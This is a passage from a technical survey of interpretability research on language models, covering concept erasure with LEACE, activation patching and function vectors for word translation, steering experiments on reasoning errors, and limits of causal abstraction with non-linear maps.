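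| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 | −44.2 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 | −27.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 | −9.4 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 | +0.5 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 | +0.5 |

A linear probe found the start of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always giving the more common label. But removing that information did no harm, so the output step apparently doesn't rely on it. BERT may have used it in an earlier layer.

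The dependency result is much weaker than it looks. BERT's hidden states have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions leaves almost nothing, and removing random directions does nearly as much damage. When Elazar and colleagues repeated the experiment with masked words, they counted 820 removed directions, which is more than the number of dimensions. Accuracy fell to 4.67% whether they removed those directions or random ones.

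They also report that a probe's accuracy is unrelated to a property's importance, with a rank correlation of only 0.085. But this depends on how one measures importance. If we rank the properties by how much more damage removing them did than random removal, the correlation is about 0.58. With only six properties, neither correlation is reliable. The phrase boundaries are better evidence that a property can be easy to decode and still go unused.

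With masked words, removing information about the 12 part-of-speech tags lowered accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82.3% to 16.6%, while random removal left it at 83.5%. Accuracy on nouns fell only from 42.9% to 34.3%. In some sentences, the model predicted "rotate", "say" and "final" in place of "and", "of" and "a". Such errors would be expected if the model could no longer use information about which part of speech fit the sentence. General damage would more likely have caused a larger drop on nouns too.

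### What linear removal leaves behind

*LEACE* (2023) replaces the repeated projections with a single formula. As with the centred language vectors discussed earlier, no linear classifier can achieve a lower cross-entropy than one that ignores the vectors if every class has the same mean. The converse also holds, so making the means equal is both necessary and sufficient. The formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

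Here μ is the overall mean, and W rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in all directions. P keeps only the directions that correlate with the labels, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. The formula subtracts only the resulting component from x. Among all affine functions that equalise the means, it changes the vectors least in mean squared distance.

Suppose a vector is (z + n, n), where z is the label (+1 or −1) and n is a number unrelated to it. An ordinary projection would set the first coordinate to zero, giving (0, n). LEACE removes only the label, giving (n, n).

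To erase information about 18 part-of-speech tags, LEACE removed 17 dimensions from BERT's hidden states. Iterative nullspace projection removed 360 in 20 rounds, after which a classifier could still predict tags better than by always guessing the most common one. The property's apparent location also depended on the method, since removal did the most damage at layer 11 with LEACE but at layer 6 with iterative projection. Elazar and colleagues had also found the largest effect at layer 11 after subtracting the effect of random removal, which suggests that the peak at layer 6 reflects general damage.

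A non-linear reader may still recover the property. In the exclusive-or example, the points with either label have the mean (0.5, 0.5), so LEACE leaves all four points where they are, and the network with two hidden units still gets every label right. (The guarantee doesn't cover accuracy either, since a well-placed line still gets three of the four right. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) similarly points out that equal means don't prevent a linear score from ranking members of one group above the other.)

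BERT's layers are non-linear, so they can use information that a linear probe can't find. When Elazar and colleagues removed the 12 tags from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers lost only 5.7 to 12.7 points, because the later layers had made the tags linearly readable again. So if removing a property from a middle layer doesn't hurt the model's performance, the model may still be using the property in a form that the removal missed.

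To prevent this recovery, *LEACE* erases the property at the input to every layer in turn. The table gives the loss in bits per byte of text for some of the models. SAL is an older linear eraser that also equalises the means. The last row is for a predictor that uses only how common each token is.

| | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
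| Random directions erased | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Parts of speech erased with LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 2.25 | 3.20 |
| Parts of speech erased with SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.44 | 4.69 |
| Token frequencies only | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

*LEACE* takes the increases as strong evidence that these models rely heavily on linearly encoded parts of speech. They probably do, but the size of the effect is hard to interpret. After the erasure, Pythia 12B predicts text less accurately than token frequencies alone would. Losing only part-of-speech information shouldn't make a model worse than one that ignores context, so the erasure must also have given the later layers inputs they couldn't handle. The random control can't rule this out, because it erases the same number of directions but probably ones that matter much less to the model. The gap between LEACE and SAL also shows how much the damage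 depends on the method, even when both remove the same property.

### Replacing the word or the language

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, used activation patching on word translation in Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. Each prompt contains five translated words as examples, then a new word to translate. For example, one prompt might contain the German word for "book", to be translated into Italian, and another the French word for "lemon", to be translated into Chinese. Dumas and colleagues saved the hidden state at the last token of the first prompt and inserted it at the last token of the second, one layer at a time, for 200 pairs of prompts.

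| Layer of the replacement | What the model tends to answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "book" in Italian |

From layer 12, the inserted state specifies Italian but not which word, so the model takes "lemon" from the rest of the second prompt. The state at the last token specifies "book" only in later layers. Qian and Scherrer found the same order in Gemma 3 4B, where the output language was fixed one layer before the content. Dumas and colleagues mention that another group found the opposite order for factual questions, so the order may depend on the task.

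No layer in this experiment produced "book" in Chinese, because the state never held the word without the language. So the model might either represent the meaning separately from the language, or hold a language-specific version of each word and translate between particular pairs of languages.

To decide between them, Dumas and colleagues replaced the hidden states at the word being translated, where the output language shouldn't matter yet. They ran prompts that gave "book" in several languages, averaged the hidden states at the word's last token, and used the average to replace the states for "lemon" from a chosen layer upward. When they started at any layer up to 15, the model tended to answer with "book" in Chinese. Starting later had little effect, presumably because the meaning of "lemon" had already reached the prompt's last token.

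Averaging over languages improved the translations, and the results were similar in six other models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. If the state for a word is the sum of a part for its meaning and a part for its language, as the shift method assumes, averaging over languages keeps the meaning part and blends the language parts. Dumas and colleagues argue that if each language had its own unrelated vector for "book", the average would be a mixture that the model couldn't use.

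The improvement therefore supports the shift method's assumption, but not conclusively. An average of five unrelated vectors still contains each of them at a fifth of its strength, and the later layers might extract the relevant one. Averaging could also help by resolving ambiguity. The English word "book" can also mean "reserve", but its translations usually can't. Averaging over several English prompts that make the meaning clear would show how much of the improvement comes from resolving ambiguity.

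### Adding a vector that starts translation

A function vector is a single vector, built from the model's own activity on examples of a task, that makes the model perform the task without the examples. Todd and colleagues introduced the method in 2024. Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, applied it to translation in three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters: Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Tiny Aya. The attention part of each layer has several heads, which each move information between positions in their own way, and the vector comes from a few of them:

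1. Write prompts with pairs of English and French words, followed by a new English word.
2. Corrupt a copy of each prompt by shuffling the French words among the examples.
3. Average each head's output over the correct prompts. Insert the average into a run on a corrupted prompt, and record how much the probability of the correct answer rises.
4. Add up the average outputs of the heads that raise it most. The sum is the function vector v.
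5. Give the model an English word without any examples, and add the vector to the hidden state h at one layer:

h′ = h + α‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Multiplying by ‖h‖, the length of the hidden state, keeps the addition in proportion as hidden states get longer in later layers. The factor α sets the strength of the addition.

Laiyk and colleagues built one vector from French examples, one from German and one from Spanish. They tested the vectors on 120 English words and their correct translations into those three languages and Italian, Portuguese, Russian, Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Hindi. On average over the three vectors, the correct translation moved up the ranking in all ten languages. For "password", the tokens that gained most in Gemma included the Spanish "contraseña" and the Russian "пароль". They also included "parole", listed as French, although the French for "password" is "mot de passe".

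The correct word can rise in rank and still be far from first. Laiyk and colleagues point out that a move from rank 10,000 to rank 5,000 counts as a large improvement, and they don't report how often the correct word came first.

The vectors for different languages also come from largely the same heads. Of the ten highest-ranked heads, all the translation directions compared shared 8 in Gemma, 7 in Llama and 6 in Tiny Aya. Laiyk and colleagues conclude that the vector carries a general signal to translate. But they built their vectors from translations from English into three European languages, and vectors built from Hindi or Chinese examples might share fewer heads.

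They then removed the vector's direction from the hidden states. Correct translations ranked lower, again even in languages that hadn't contributed to the vector, while scores on eleven general tests hardly changed. They put the largest change at 1–2 points, but Gemma's accuracy on one set of yes/no questions fell from 73% to 70%. Three of the eleven tests were in German, Spanish and French, so the removal seems to affect translating more than understanding the languages.

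### What the added vector means for the linear question

The same function vector works for "password" and "wallet", so it can't contain either translation. The translations must come from the word's hidden state and from the layers above the point where the vector is added. The shift method doesn't use these layers, while a function vector relies on them to finish the translation. Adding one vector can therefore start a translation even if no linear function could complete it.

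These results don't show how non-linear F is. If F were affine, the vector would act like the language bonus in the shift method, raising the score of "contraseña" by the same amount whether the English word was "password" or "wallet". That might still bring "contraseña" to the top for "password" if it was already the highest-ranked Spanish word. One could test this by measuring how much the vector changes the score of "contraseña" for each source word. If the change is much larger for "password", the later layers are combining the instruction with the word, which an affine function can't do.

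Laiyk and colleagues don't report the scores in this form, but they found the vectors work best in the middle layers. If the vectors simply raised the scores of foreign words, they should also work near the output, so the later layers probably do more than pass them along.

### Decodable but not correctable

Adding a vector doesn't always help, even where a probe succeeds. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied medical exam questions that Llama-3.1-8B answers correctly in at least 60% of its attempts but sometimes gets wrong after a long chain of reasoning. Liu calls wrong answers to these questions "overthinking".

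A linear probe separated overthinking errors from other wrong answers with 71.6% accuracy, only 4.9 points better than always giving the more common label. The abstract calls this figure balanced accuracy, which weights both kinds of wrong answer equally, but the results give a balanced accuracy of 62.3%. A different probe separated overthinking errors from correct answers with 81.5% accuracy.

Liu then tried to correct the errors by adding fixed vectors to the hidden states, in 29 configurations on 1,273 test questions. None reliably improved accuracy. The main version lowered it by 0.2 points, and a vector based on the general difference between right and wrong answers lowered it by 12.1 points. The same code changed whether the model refuses requests, so the failure wasn't a programming error.

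Removing the overthinking direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing random directions raised it by 0.3 on average. Liu suggests that the direction overlaps with others the model needs for reasoning, but adds that it might itself be necessary for answering correctly. Liu calls this removal LEACE in the abstract, but explains in a footnote that it was a simpler projection and that full LEACE remains untested. A small non-linear network trained to adjust the hidden states raised accuracy by 2.8 points, correcting 140 wrong answers but making 104 correct ones wrong.

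The attempt to correct the model may have failed partly because the probe detects a consequence of the error. The probe used the hidden state at the end of the model's response. At the end of the question, before the model had written anything, a probe reached only 54.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. If the signal appears only as the reasoning goes wrong, changing it may not fix the reasoning. The results show that changing the signal is a poor way to correct the model, but they can't show that the model never uses it.

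### When the map can do the work

The small non-linear network in Liu's study raises the problem of capacity again. If researchers can use any function to decide how to change a hidden state, the function itself may produce the behaviour they were looking for in the model.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, by Sutter, Minder and colleagues, shows how far this can go. (Tiago Pimentel, who had argued for the strongest probe in 2020, is one of the co-authors.) It concerns causal abstraction, the method mentioned earlier for matching a network to an algorithm, which works like this:

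1. Choose an algorithm with intermediate steps, such as "identify the meaning, then find the French word for it".
2. Fit an invertible function φ, the alignment map, that turns a hidden state into a list of variables, some of which stand for the intermediate step.
3. Run the network on "nose" and on "dog". Replace the variables for the meaning of "nose" with those for "dog".
4. Turn the result back into a hidden state with φ⁻¹ and let the network finish.
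5. Check whether the output is what the algorithm would give after the same swap, in this case "chien". The share of matches is the interchange intervention accuracy.

Researchers usually require the map φ to be linear, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't. Sutter and colleagues proved that unrestricted maps can match any network to any algorithm, provided the network has different hidden states for different inputs and suitable hidden states for every possible output. The formal definition of causal abstraction also requires the network and the algorithm to give the same answers on ordinary inputs.

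The assumptions let φ act as a lookup table that contains the dictionary itself. If "nose" has its own hidden state, φ can label that state NOSE, however the network's vectors are arranged. After the swap to DOG, φ⁻¹ only has to return a hidden state that makes the network output "chien", and the assumption about outputs guarantees that one exists.

Sutter and colleagues used a task in which a language model has to work out who receives something, as in "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to ___." With non-linear maps, language models with random weights and the smallest trained models in the Pythia family all reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy, although none of them can do the task. Earlier researchers had found with linear maps that the first layer of a small network is the easiest to match to the algorithm, but this pattern disappeared with more powerful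 maps.

Restricting φ to linear functions avoids the problem, but it assumes that the network encodes the steps linearly, which is often what the researcher wants to find out. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose between a simple map, which may miss steps that the network encodes, and a complex one, which may appear to find steps that the network doesn't encode.

Researchers can partly address this problem in three ways. They can test φ on words not used to fit it, because the theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that one can learn it from some words and apply it to others. They can reject maps that return hidden states unlike any that real text produces, since the theorem allows φ⁻¹ to use any state with the right output. They can also report how complex a map has to be. In the Pythia models, the complexity needed for a perfect match fell as training progressed,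 so the trained model does differ from the random one, even when both can reach 100%.

### When to call it a representation

Philosophers have tried to define when a pattern inside a system represents something. In *Operationalizing Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), Harding proposes three criteria for language models:

- **Information:** the pattern carries information about the property.
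- **Use:** the model uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the pattern can be wrong about the property.

For translation, the information criterion is met almost trivially if it means mutual information, since any vector that identifies "nose" also determines "nez". Testing the use criterion requires interventions such as those of Dumas and colleagues. Testing the misrepresentation criterion requires looking at the model's errors. Suppose a model translates "library" as "librairie", which is French for a bookshop. If its hidden state at some layer has the value that normally leads to "librairie", the state misrepresents the word's meaning, and this explains the wrong answer. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a network outputs the wrong label because an internal variable represents two different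 inputs as the same.

Whether a state can be wrong may also depend on which kind of decoder is considered. *Use and usability* (2026) considers the case where only linearly decodable information counts as usable. Even the best linear decoder will then make some mistakes, which could be called misrepresentations, although an unrestricted decoder might make none. The paper adds that having information in a readable format may not be enough if no other part of the system receives it.

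*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) considers Harding's third criterion redundant for beliefs, and *Representation in large language models* leaves it out too. The latter also objects to making representation relative to a task, because claims about representation then become less general and so less useful as explanations.

For word translation, it seems to be an advantage to judge what a hidden state represents relative to a task. The state for "nose" might represent "nez" when the prompt asks for French, but not in an ordinary English sentence, where the French word isn't needed. A probe could find "nez" in both cases, while replacing the state could show whether the model uses it in each.
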